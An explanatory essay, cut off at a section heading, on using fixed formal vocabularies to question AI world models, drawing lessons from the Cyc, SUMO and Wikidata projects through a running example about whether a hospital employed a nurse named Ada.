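# What Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata teach about formal query languages for AI world models

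## What a fixed vocabulary for questioning a world model is

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how the world is and assigns probabilities to statements about it. One proposed way to find out what a world model contains is to question it in a formal language with a fixed vocabulary, which is a list of the predicates, classes and constants from which anyone may build a question. A predicate is a named property or relation with a fixed number of arguments; employs(organisation, person) has two. A class is a kind of thing, such as hospital, and a constant names one particular thing, such as a specific hospital in Leeds. Supporters hope that each question will then have one settled meaning, which questions in ordinary English often lack.

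The Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata projects have written such lists at large scale, though as vocabularies for recording knowledge rather than for questioning a world model.

### Why anyone would question a world model

The phrase "world model" has no agreed scope. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition, "some piece of software's model of the world", and notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" does not define how much of the world its model covers. It may include social and mental life as well as physics. This breadth matters because many of the questions people would want to ask concern contracts, intentions and ownership, where words are least precise.

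Scientist AI is a useful example because it is designed mainly to answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world and does not pursue goals in it. Its world model proposes causal theories to explain its observations, and gives more weight to theories that predict the data well and can be stated briefly. Its inference machine takes a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. One planned use is as a guardrail for other AIs. Before another AI acts, the system estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold.

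Such a guardrail is of little use if its probability reflects what people tend to write about actions of that sort. A language model trained on text assigns probabilities to strings of words, and a string can be likely because it is true or because people like repeating it. Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt does not fix this. Bengio and colleagues point out that people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes anyway, so the text that follows it may be false. They propose separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The system observes the first and treats the second as a hidden variable, one possible cause of the writing among others, such as the author's intentions.

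The successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), turns this into a format for training data with two kinds of record. A factual observation holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act holds the fact that a named source said something, with the venue and the time. If a neighbour posts in March 2024 that Ada works at St Mary's hospital, the dataset contains only the neighbour's post. Whether Ada works there is an unobserved variable. Training makes the system assign it a probability, because the truth of a claim must be among the candidate explanations for why someone made it. The user can then enter a statement and get back its probability. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, the input is a sentence about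 rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

This is a design, not a working system. The 2026 paper states requirements for sorting the records but gives no algorithm for doing so. Its case for accuracy also depends on an explicit assumption that, with enough data and computation, the trained model will interpret natural-language statements as their users intend. The paper suggests testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. The argument that a misreading should fit badly with the many other records that bear on the same fact is reasonable, but it concerns convergence in the long run and is strongest when a sentence has one intended reading.

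### One sentence, several questions

The answer to "Did Ada work for the hospital in 2024?" depends on what "work for" covers. If Ada was a nurse who spent most of that year on the wards at St Mary's while an agency paid her wages, the payroll clerk would say no and a patient would say yes, even if they agreed about everything she did. The answers would change again if she was a contractor who repaired the scanners or a volunteer who pushed the library trolley. The rest of the question is also ambiguous, since "in 2024" might mean a single shift or the whole year, and the city may have two hospitals and several Adas.

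Researchers who build text-to-SQL systems, which translate English questions into the standard query language for databases, have had to make this precise. *ABISS* (2026), an evaluation of such systems, counts a question as ambiguous if it maps to two or more non-equivalent formal queries, and two queries as non-equivalent if their results would differ in some possible state of the database. The queries for "on the payroll" and "worked on the wards" are non-equivalent because their results would differ if Ada were an agency nurse, even if she is not one.

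In database tests, capable models often fail to report every reading of an ambiguous question. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) describes a test with 120 ambiguous questions per model. When asked plainly for the readings they had left out, models could compute 49 to 66% of them, depending on the model. Even on questions where a model got every unambiguous version right, it gave all the readings of the ambiguous one only 12 to 28% of the time. Users therefore often saw one answer, with no sign that a choice had been made, even when the model could compute the others. These are database tasks, where the tables and columns are already defined. Whether the rates carry over to questions about the world at large is unknown, though it is hard to see why the problem would shrink.

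*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a particular model can produce. It finds that the second number varies considerably between models, and that larger models tend to cover more of the correct answers. A developer who asks two systems about Ada in English may therefore be comparing answers to different sets of questions.

### What a formal query is

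A formal query is a question written as a formula *q* over a vocabulary *V*. The simplest formula is a predicate with its arguments filled in, and larger ones combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". Since the question about Ada mentions a year, it needs a three-place predicate such as employsIn(organisation, person, year). The formula employsIn(StMarys, Ada, 2024) is either true or false. If a variable replaces Ada, the answer is a list of everyone the hospital employed that year.

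Put to a database, the first query gets a yes or a no. Put to a world model, it gets a probability, P(*q* given the evidence). *Foundations of MT-PDCL* (2026), a paper on logic programs with random elements, shows how the two fit together. Fix every uncertain matter one way or the other and the result is a possible world, in which a query without variables is simply true or false. The probability of the query is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true:

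$$P(q \mid e) = \sum_{w \,:\, q \text{ true in } w} P(w \mid e)$$

where *e* is the evidence (the paper has an integral in place of the sum, and leaves the evidence implicit).

An example with invented numbers shows the benefit. Suppose a model, given its evidence, assigns these probabilities to Ada's tie with the hospital in 2024, treating the ties as mutually exclusive: employee 0.10, agency nurse 0.55, contractor 0.05, volunteer 0.15, no tie at all 0.15. Three formal queries then replace the English sentence.

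| Reading | Formal query | Ties that make it true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hospital's payroll | employsIn(StMarys, Ada, 2024) | employee | 0.10 |
| Did paid work there | hasPaidWorker(StMarys, Ada, 2024) | employee, agency nurse, contractor | 0.70 |
| Worked there on any terms | hasWorker(StMarys, Ada, 2024) | the same and volunteer | 0.85 |

A model that has to answer the English question with one number may silently pick one of these three rows, or it may average them. Averaging is closer to what the 2026 Scientist AI paper asks for. Where the intended reading remains unclear, Bengio and colleagues want the ambiguity to appear as uncertainty in the answer, so that the model does not settle confidently on a misreading. With equal weight on each row, the answer is 0.55. The person who receives it cannot tell doubt about Ada from doubt about the question, because a model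 that was certain of the question's meaning but had weak evidence could also give 0.55.

A blend of readings may be tolerable, even welcome, in a guardrail, which can err on the side of caution. The 2025 proposal treats it as an advantage, since the system considers every plausible reading of a safety rule and can reject an action that is harmful under some of them. But someone who wants to know what the model represents about Ada, or to check one of its answers against a payroll, cannot use a blend. The case for a fixed vocabulary is stronger for these uses.

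The Scientist AI papers do not commit to a fixed vocabulary. The 2025 paper allows theories and queries in natural language or a formal language. The 2026 paper treats each whole statement as a single true-or-false variable and builds queries by combining these variables with "and" and "not". Statements can also be in mathematics or code, but the combining rules don't use the structure inside any statement. "The hospital employed Ada" and "Ada was on the hospital's staff" are therefore separate variables, and only training can connect them. This approach covers nearly everything that anyone can put into words, whereas a formal language limited to *V* can't express questions for which *V* has no terms.

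A formal query also does not guarantee an honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. A developer can reward true answers only on matters the developer can observe, and a system that learns to give true answers there need not report its own best guess elsewhere. A formula fixes the question, but it leaves open whether the number returned is the model's own probability and how a learned model comes to attach the right meaning to a symbol like employsIn.

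### Vocabulary, axioms and stored facts

People who discuss projects like Cyc often confuse vocabularies, axioms, stored facts, ontologies and knowledge bases, which fail in different ways. A vocabulary is only a list of terms, such as employsIn, hasWorker, StMarys and Ada, and contains no claims about anybody. An axiom is a formal rule that restricts what a predicate can mean or lets a system derive new statements, for example "if an organisation employs a person in a year, then it has that person as a worker in that year". A stored fact is a particular statement, such as employsIn(StMarys, Bo, 2024). An ontology is a vocabulary plus the classes, hierarchy and rules that define how its terms relate. A knowledge base is a store of facts and axioms written in a vocabulary.

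Removing one of these at a time shows what each does. Without the fact about Bo, the query employsIn(StMarys, Bo, 2024) still makes sense, but the store can't answer it. Without the axiom, but with the fact still in place, the store can confirm that the hospital employed Bo but can't conclude that Bo worked there. Without the predicate hasWorker, the vocabulary can't express that the volunteer with the library trolley works at the hospital, however much anyone knows about her.

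When a learned model replaces the store, axioms can also serve as checks on its answers. Soru (2026) gives the general rule in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, a vision paper for a system he has not built: if statement A entails statement B, the probability of A must not exceed that of B. His example is a computer vision system that gives 0.9 to "cup" and 0.6 to "container", and he proposes a correction step that would move such scores to the nearest set that obeys the axioms. In Ada's case, the axiom about employment requires that employsIn never score higher than hasWorker. If it does, the inequality alone will not show whether the model is incoherent or has read one of the predicates differently from the person who wrote it. In the second case, the correction would hide the misunderstanding.

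Axioms also blur the division between language and knowledge. "Whoever employs a person has that person as a worker" seems to be part of what the words mean, while "Every hospital employs at least one doctor" seems to be a fact about hospitals. Yet a logician would write both in the same form, and a knowledge base would store them side by side. Anyone who wants a vocabulary without the knowledge has to decide which axioms to keep, and there is no clean test for that.

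### Who supplies the knowledge

Cyc is the oldest of the three projects. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, the things people know but rarely say, as logical statements from which an inference program could derive answers. Its staff wrote most of the terms and rules by hand over several decades.

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, came out of an effort in the early 2000s to agree on a standard upper ontology, an ontology of the most general categories, such as object, process and quality, that could apply across all subject areas. It focuses on definitions and axioms more than on facts about particular people and places.

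Wikidata, which the Wikimedia movement launched in 2012, is a public database that volunteers edit. Its word for a predicate is "property", and a statement links an item to a value through a property such as "employer". Anyone can query it in SPARQL, the standard query language for databases made of such statements.

To varying degrees, Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata all had to produce the knowledge along with the vocabulary. For Cyc to answer a question about an agency nurse, somebody had to provide the predicates, the rules about agencies and wages, and either the facts about the nurse or rules for deriving them. In the proposal for questioning a world model, people write the predicates and perhaps a few axioms, and training supplies the rest. Soru argues that earlier attempts to combine ontologies with probability lacked a large-scale source of numbers, which language models now provide. He concedes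 that the numbers shift between models and between phrasings, which is a large concession because the vocabulary is meant to provide stable meanings.

If the change matters as much as its advocates hope, much of the trouble with Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata came from writing down the knowledge, as when facts or rules were missing or entries went out of date. A learned model would avoid most of that. But some of the trouble may have come from the vocabulary itself, as when two careful people applied a predicate differently, or nobody thought to include a distinction until a question needed it. A learned model queried with the same vocabulary would still have those problems. Suppose *V* contains employsIn and no other predicate about work. Then even the best-informed model, asked about Ada, can only return 0.10, and its answer leaves out that it gives more than half of its probability to her being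 an agency nurse.

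## How Cyc was built, and how its forecasts turned out

Lenat began Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to fix two weaknesses of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to one narrow specialty. They failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, and adding knowledge to them was slow. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed both problems on a lack of general knowledge about the world and proposed to write that knowledge down by hand. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) calls using logic to represent such knowledge a classic approach, familiar in concept to Aristotle and Leibniz.

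### The encyclopedia plan of 1985

The plan started from a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. Lenat's group would first encode about 400 of them, roughly 1,000 paragraphs, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Two articles were the same type if a person could produce the second by copying and editing the first, so lions and tigers were one type, while cheese and cheesemaking were two. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would add the other 99 percent by copying and editing existing entries. Someone entering Britannia metal, for example, would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed.

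The first 400 articles needed more care. For each one, the group encoded what the text stated and generalised each fact to the broadest category for which it held. They then did the same for facts the article left out because readers were assumed to know them. They also collected questions that a reader should be able to answer, and added the missing knowledge whenever Cyc got one wrong. The first article they tried was three sentences long and described coke, the fuel. It left out, for example, that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that people group fuels by what they do rather than how they look, and that nobody would make coke unless it was worth more than the coal used to make it.

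Cyc's vocabulary grew as its builders worked. They found six readings of "Grebes have small wings" and gave each its own predicate. For example, the wings might be small in absolute terms, compared with the wings of most aquatic birds, or compared with the rest of the grebe's body. In autumn 1985, an average article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts, and the plan depended on that rate falling to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles.

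Lenat and colleagues estimated the labour at one paragraph per person per day, or about 150 person-years, which matches 30,000 short articles at 200 working days a year. This estimate covers only the staff doing the copying and editing. The group expected its own share of the work, which included the first half of the common-sense knowledge, to go much more slowly, and gave no figure for it.

They also said what would count as failure. If they could not represent one article of each type within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". If the representation language kept needing additions, they would have to redesign it, perhaps falling back on a simpler, fixed language and accepting some awkward statements.

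### From the printed text to what it leaves out

By 1990 the group had changed its target from the printed words of a text to the knowledge that a reader needs to make sense of them. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical essay that draws on decades of Lenat's papers, talks and interviews, is the fullest history of the project. It describes a midterm report in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha announced the change as a move "from the black to the white".

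Liu presents this as the project's most important change in those years, but the 1985 method already included a step for unstated facts, so it was a change of emphasis. One of the 1985 examples, suggested by the computer scientist John McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To follow it, a program needs information that an encyclopedia would have no reason to print: that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, that news of famous people's deaths travels, and that it is especially likely to reach an old enemy.

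Progress toward the new target was harder to measure than progress through an encyclopedia, because common sense has no known size. According to Liu, Lenat and Guha reported about a million assertions (Cyc's word for any stored statement, whether a fact or a rule) and 50,000 concepts, and guessed that this was 0.1% of common sense. They thought Cyc would need 10 to 50% before it could take over adding knowledge by reading text, which Lenat called priming the knowledge pump, and they expected to get there by 1995. That date is hard to reconcile with their estimate, because even 10% would be 100 million assertions. The group would have had to multiply its stock by a hundred in about five years, after spending a similar time on the first million.

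### A more expressive language

Around the same time the group replaced the language in which it wrote everything. The original one used frames, records with named slots for values. The frame for coke, for instance, had a slot called "color" that held "Gray". Frames suit statements that link one thing to one value. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists what they handled badly:

- relations among three or more things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio";
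- beliefs and wishes, such as what one government thinks another wanted;
- statements with "every" and "some", such as "Every married person married someone";
- statements about other statements, and statements limited to particular circumstances.

The question whether a hospital employed Ada in 2024 would have fallen under the first heading, because employsIn has three arguments.

The replacement, CycL, was built on first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic in which predicates can take any number of arguments and variables can range over things. Extensions allowed statements about predicates and about other statements, which makes it a higher-order logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) dates the change to the late 1980s, while Liu places it around 1990. In 1985 Lenat had thought that if the earlier language failed, the project might move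 to something simpler. Instead it moved to a more expressive language, which made inference harder. Lenat gave up completeness, so Cyc would sometimes miss conclusions that followed from what it contained, and the team wrote specialised inference modules to make it fast enough to use.

The team also dropped the numeric certainty factors that each assertion had originally carried. No one knew the right values, and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules. Most assertions then became true by default. Lenat objected to probabilities that people make up. A learned world model would get its probabilities from training, so it need not have this problem, though its numbers could be wrong in other ways.

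It is unclear how much work the change of language took. Liu writes that by 1995 the staff had re-entered a million assertions by hand in the new language, which took 100 person-years. Lenat's 1995 article also gives a million hand-written axioms and 100 person-years of effort, along with about 100,000 concepts, but it counts the effort from 1984 and does not mention re-entry. The assertion count was therefore about a million in both 1990 and 1995, while the number of concepts doubled. A 1995 FAQ about Cyc put the total at only about 400,000 "significant assertions". This figure may be lower because it leaves out assertions that were not considered significant.

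### Cycorp and its customers

As MCC wound down, the group left and formed a company, Cycorp, in January 1995, with Lenat as president. Much of its early money came from the US government. Liu reports that the project had cost about $60 million by 2002, of which the military had paid $25 million, and that in 2005 Lenat said about half of Cycorp's revenue came from government agencies. Liu sums this up as the military paying for half, which is a little too strong because $25 million is 42% of $60 million and the 2005 figure covers all government agencies, not just the military. The largest government application with a published description is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks.

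Cyc's commercial customers included the search engine Lycos, which used it to interpret ambiguous search terms, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and, around 2016, the bank Goldman Sachs. The best-documented civilian project began in 2007 with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, and aimed to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). According to Liu, users typed requests in restricted English, Cyc suggested pieces of formal query that might match, and the users clicked on the ones they meant. This settled what the request meant before Cyc searched for an answer, much as a fixed query vocabulary is meant to do.

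The Cleveland work is also the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was reusable. Lenat claimed in a 2019 presentation, which Liu cites, that the project needed only 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries already existed. No outsider appears to have checked the 95% figure.

In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as essentially done, with only specialised knowledge left to add, and a new company called Lucid began to market it. Cycorp withdrew the free public version the following year. Lenat died in 2023. When Liu published the essay in 2025, Cycorp relied on commercial contracts, and Liu found no sign that Cyc had begun to learn by itself.

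### The forecasts beside the outcomes

The table compares Lenat's main forecasts with what happened. The 1985 and 1995 forecasts come from his papers, and the others come from Liu's collection of his reports and interviews.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff finish most of a 30,000-article encyclopedia in about ten years | The group turned to unstated common sense by 1990, and Lenat's 1995 article gives no count of articles |
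| 1990 | Cyc holds enough to learn by reading by 1995 | In 1995 Lenat said the project was moving towards that point |
| 1991 | The break-even point, about 10 million facts, arrives in 1994 or 1995 | About 1 million in 1995 and 1.5 million in 2001 |
| 1991 | The finished Cyc has about 1 million concepts | About 100,000 in 1995 |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In a 2006 test, about half the sentences that Cyc translated into its own language were correct |
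| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything people collectively know by 2011 | 15 million in 2015 and about 30 million in 2022 |
| 2015 | The knowledge needed for self-directed learning is 95% in place | In 2023 staff still checked each new axiom by hand |

Liu reads the 1995 statement as a prediction that Cyc would be learning on its own within the decade. Lenat's wording was looser, and he added that he had thought in 1984 that the project had little chance of success. The 2001 forecast is harder to excuse because it relied on the public to enter 10 million assertions in 2002 alone, more than six times what the staff had entered in 17 years.

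Lenat supported the million-concept forecast with several rough estimates that gave similar totals. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, assumed 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 and four new concepts an hour, which gives 800,000. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep, so at 16 waking hours a day his method gives about half a million. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence for the forecast, because each depends on a multiplier its author chose.

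By 1995 Lenat was calling the exact number of concepts a red herring. CycL has functions that build names out of other names, so LiquidForm(nitrogen) refers to liquid nitrogen without anyone adding a new term. Likewise, how much a vocabulary written only for questions could express would depend on how its terms can be combined as well as on how many it has.

The forecasts were wrong partly because the threshold kept changing. Lenat recalled in 1995 that the original idea had been to write a million axioms by hand, after which reading and machine learning would take over. The percentages in the 1990 report imply a threshold somewhere between 100 and 500 million. In 1991 it was 10 million facts. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, Lenat said it was 95% of the way there, which puts the threshold at about 16 million. Cyc's 30 million assertions exceed all of these thresholds except the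 one from 1990, and are only 6 to 30% of that one.

The evidence leans against the 1990 estimate, though it can't rule out that the estimate was right and Cyc never got a fair test. Lenat had argued that programs could not understand ordinary language until they had a large stock of common sense, because the meaning of "pen" in "The box is in the pen" depends on knowing the sizes of boxes and pens. After people had been adding common sense to Cyc for nearly four decades, Lenat and Marcus wrote that its language understanding was often not good enough, and certainly worse than that of chatbots trained on text. Hand-written common sense may still help with such sentences, but it did not bring Cyc to the turning point at which it would do its own reading, and programs that started without it got further with language.

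### Thirty million assertions at 80 minutes each

The cost figures do not fit together either. Liu gives totals of 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or $100,000 per person-year and just under $7 per assertion. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, and their "few million person-hours" agrees with it, since 2,000 people working 2,000 hours each would put in 4 million hours. Liu also passes on an estimate from Lenat that writing one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw the knowledge out of people beforehand and test the rule afterwards. At that rate,

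$$30{,}000{,}000 \times 80 \text{ minutes} = 40{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours} = 20{,}000 \text{ person-years},$$

which is ten times the reported effort. Put the other way, 2,000 person-years would have paid for about 3 million such rules.

Splitting the total by period makes the mismatch clearer. The 1995 article gives the effort up to that year. Liu's $60 million, at $100,000 per person-year, implies about 600 person-years in total through 2002. The rates below are rough estimates from these figures, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

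| Period | Assertions added | Person-years | Minutes per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1995 | 1 million | 100 | 12 |
| 1995–2002 | 0.5 million | 500 | 120 |
| 2002–2022 | 28.5 million | 1,400 | 6 |

The counts probably included different things at different times, since the same kind of work is unlikely to have become ten times slower and then twenty times faster. With the lower 1995 figure of 400,000, the first two rates become 30 and 55 minutes, which are much steadier and closer to Lenat's 80. The "significant" assertions of 1995 may therefore have been nearer to what he meant by a rule.

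Many assertions must have been quick to write. Lenat mentions a thousand of the form "Surgeons are doctors", which should take about a minute each. Others were entered with faster tools. Liu reports that a lightly trained intelligence specialist could add up to 100 assertions an hour to the Terrorism Knowledge Base. Assertions for particular customers may also have been easier to write than common-sense ones, because a business usually has its rules on paper already.

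Lenat and Marcus say that the tens of millions of assertions were written by hand, that almost all are general rules of thumb, and that staff checked each for correctness, generality and placement before adding it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because an average of 8 minutes per assertion leaves little time for all that work. Even 8 minutes is an upper limit, since the 2,000 person-years also include the work of the programmers who wrote more than 1,100 inference modules. Either the 80-minute figure describes only the difficult rules, or a large part of the 30 million assertions got much less attention than the paper suggests. Neither Liu nor Lenat and Marcus give a breakdown that would show which is true.

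The number of rules is a poor measure of how much information Cyc contains. Lenat and Marcus describe a single rule saying that any two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. For the 10,000 most common types of living thing, that rule replaces about 100 million separate rules such as "no moose is a mouse". Writing them all out would have raised the count without adding any information.

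Lenat wrote in 1995 that most of the effort on Cyc had gone into recording knowledge about the concepts rather than choosing them. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a vocabulary only for asking questions and let a trained model supply the knowledge. But the two jobs were connected. The six readings of "small wings" came to light because someone was trying to encode a sentence about grebes, and a team that writes only predicates will have fewer chances to notice such ambiguities.

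### Two verdicts

Lenat and Marcus, writing in the last year of Lenat's life, credit Cyc with a language that can express nearly anything people say to one another, and with answers that include every step of reasoning and the source of every rule. They also describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic on links between genetic mutations and disease. Statistics alone produced very noisy links. For each one, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. Such a chain usually predicted something else about the patient that could be checked in the records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level. Cyc was far faster at explaining a link that statistics had suggested than at proposing plausible chains unprompted. Lenat and Marcus criticize Cyc for often being too slow and for having knowledge that is often not broad or deep enough.

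Liu concludes that Cyc failed by Lenat's own standard, which was a system that would go on to learn for itself. Liu adds that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, that outside researchers found it hard to use, and that its known commercial uses resemble services that IBM and Oracle sell. Liu could find only two applications with detailed public descriptions, the Terrorism Knowledge Base and the Cleveland query system. Cycorp kept most of its work private, so the lack of evidence for a competitive advantage doesn't prove there was none, though the company had strong reason to publish a clear success.

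Both sides accept that Cyc never reached the point of learning from text by itself. They disagree about whether the hand-built store was still worth having, and comparing Cyc with a simpler system on the same task would help a lot to settle that. In 1995 Lenat himself asked how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc, and answered that nobody knew and that experience would decide. Liu quotes a 2015 article by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus, who later wrote with Lenat, which found that no one had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Several organisations had evaluated it privately but had not released the results.

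## How a predicate is given its meaning

Lenat's group found six readings of "Grebes have small wings" and gave each its own predicate. This helps only if later users can tell which reading each predicate stands for. Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata all attach two things to their predicates: formal statements, which a program can apply, and explanations in ordinary language. Each also has a predicate for employment, so the example of Ada and the hospital works as a test of all three.

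### Cyc's employees

Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* (1997), a public release of the top layer of Cyc's vocabulary, has an entry for a predicate called employees. Its formal part consists of a few short lines, including these:

```
(#$isa #$employees #$AsymmetricBinaryPredicate)
(#$genlPreds #$employees #$hasWorkers)
(#$arg1Isa #$employees #$Agent)
(#$arg2Isa #$employees #$Agent)
```

The prefix #$ marks a name that Cyc has defined. The isa line makes the relation asymmetric, so if A employs B, then B does not employ A. This is slightly too strong, since two neighbours could pay each other for regular work, one as a gardener and the other as a piano teacher. The genlPreds line makes hasWorkers a broader predicate that holds whenever employees holds between the same two parties. The arg1Isa and arg2Isa lines set the argument types, requiring both employer and worker to be agents. Other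 lines require the two parties to exist at the same time, make employment imply affiliation, and make the relation non-transitive, so a hospital does not automatically employ a childminder whom one of its nurses employs.

None of this mentions pay, which appears only in the English comment. According to the comment, the worker regularly does work for the employer, and the employer pays for it and directs how the worker does it. The comment also gives examples, such as Cycorp employing Lenat.

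Cyc can restrict a predicate further with if-then rules. The 1997 file has no such rules for employees, though Cycorp's private knowledge base may have had some. The file does have the terms needed to write one, including a class of work agreements and predicates that link an agreement to its employer and its employee. Rules often hold only by default, like most statements in Cyc. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes five truth values in CycL, of which only "monotonically true" and "monotonically false" rule out exceptions. A default rule therefore doesn't exclude a relation that sometimes breaks it.

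### SUMO's employs

*Towards a standard upper ontology* (Niles and Pease, 2001) proposed SUMO as a starter document for a working group of engineers, philosophers and information scientists approved by the engineering body IEEE. Its builders merged existing work. According to the header of an early SUO Working Group file, the group started from an upper ontology by the computer scientist John Sowa and added, among other things, a theory of holes, a set of axioms about time, and the "relatively noncontroversial elements" of two theories of parts and wholes. The S in SUMO stood for "Standard" in that header and for "Suggested" in a later one from the group.

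With all its subject-area extensions, SUMO now has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, or roughly three axioms per term. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* lists 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions for Cyc, or about 17 per concept, though the two projects probably count different things. According to SUMO's website, all its terms are formally defined.

The entry for employs shows how little that can mean. An older copy, SUMO's *employs*, amounts to three formal statements, here in SUO-KIF, SUMO's text notation for logic:

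```
(domain employs 1 Organization)
(domain employs 2 CognitiveAgent)
(=> (instance ?PERSON UnemployedPerson)
    (not (exists (?ORG) (employs ?ORG ?PERSON))))
```

The domain statements set the argument types. According to SUMO's documentation of domain, programs can use them to classify terms or check for errors. A program could conclude from the formula "St Mary's employs Ada" that Ada is a cognitive agent, and it could reject a formula in which the hospital employs a bed. The longer axiom means that an unemployed person has no employer. Again, pay appears only in the comment, under which the organisation has hired the person and "currently retains" them, on a salary or a contract, to provide services for pay.

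Some SUMO predicates have richer axioms. The axiom for `authors` in SUMO's *BinaryPredicate table* is that whoever authors a text carried out some process that resulted in it. A printer also meets that condition. Only the comment restricts the predicate to people who are "creatively responsible" for the text.

SUMO's builders have also linked it to all of WordNet, a database that sorts English words by sense. A link to the hiring sense of "employ" rules out the sense "use", as in employing a method. But WordNet explains each sense with a short English phrase, so the link in effect adds a second English comment.

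### Wikidata's employer

Wikidata identifies its properties by number, and employer is P108. Volunteers give each property a label, a one-line description, other names that people might search for, examples, and property constraints. The MaRDI portal, a mathematics database with its own numbering, has a copy of the employer entry. *employer (P17)* gives the description as "person or organization for which the subject works or worked" and lists other names including "employed by", "works at", "working place" and "organisation". These names help editors find the property, but they also make its meaning less precise. A nurse "works at" a hospital no matter who pays her, and "organisation" would fit a trade union or a choir.

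Wikidata's property constraints partly serve as argument types. For example, *Help:Property constraints portal/Subject class* says that anything with a date of birth should be a human or an animal. Subclasses count, so a skyscraper meets a constraint that requires a building. If an editor gives a ship a date of birth, Wikidata flags the entry but doesn't block it or conclude that the ship is an animal. Wikidata explains how to check each kind of constraint in ordinary language, so even these formal constraints depend on prose.

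*Filling in the Blanks* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wikidata has no formally defined ontology. Volunteers build its structure as they go. Editors often distinguish similar properties by cross-referencing them. The description of *occupation (P106)*, for example, directs readers to "field of work" and "position held".

### Ada in three notations

The statement that St Mary's employed Ada in 2024 looks like this in Cyc, and its nearest short equivalents in SUMO and Wikidata look like this:

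```
Cyc:       (#$holdsIn (#$YearFn 2024) (#$employees StMarys Ada))
SUMO:      (employs StMarys Ada)
Wikidata:  ASK { wd:Ada wdt:P108 wd:StMarys }
```

StMarys and Ada are placeholders; Wikidata would identify each by a number. The Wikidata line is a SPARQL query that returns yes or no, and it puts the worker first.

The notations treat the year differently. Cyc's holdsIn makes a statement true during a period. Its comment doesn't make clear whether that means the whole period, but the comment on another predicate uses the same form to mean that Bill Clinton was a Democrat throughout 1996. On that reading, the Cyc formula is false if Ada joined in March, and expressing "at some point in 2024" takes a longer formula, with a variable for an interval inside the year. SUMO's employs has no argument for a year, so a formula's author would have to add one with a separate predicate, holdsDuring.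 The Wikidata query has no time condition, so a job that ended in 1998 makes it true. Editors can attach start and end dates to a statement as qualifiers, which are details about the statement itself. A longer query can test these dates, but only where editors have entered them.

The notations' predicates also differ in whom they cover. The table applies each predicate's definition to Ada's possible ties with the hospital, using the invented probabilities from the earlier example. "Unclear" marks a case where two careful readers could disagree about whether the definition applies.

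| Ada's tie | Probability | Cyc employees | SUMO employs | Wikidata employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the payroll | 0.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agency nurse | 0.55 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Contractor | 0.05 | unclear | yes | unclear |
| Volunteer | 0.15 | no | no | unclear |
| No tie | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| Range of answers | | 0.10–0.70 | 0.15–0.70 | 0.10–0.85 |

Most of the variation comes from Ada, the agency nurse. Cyc's comment requires the employer both to pay the worker and to direct the work, but the agency pays Ada and the hospital directs her, so on a literal reading nobody employs her. Under SUMO's comment, the answer depends on which of them "hired" her.

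SUMO clearly counts the contractor who repairs the scanners, since its comment allows a contractual basis. Cyc's requirement that the employer direct the work seems to exclude him. But Cycorp's first example of employees is Perry Mason employing Paul Drake, and in the stories Drake runs his own detective agency, which Mason hires. A reader who relied on that example would count contractors, even though the definition seems to exclude them. Mason's secretary, Della Street, would have been a safer example.

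### Why axioms do not settle the meaning

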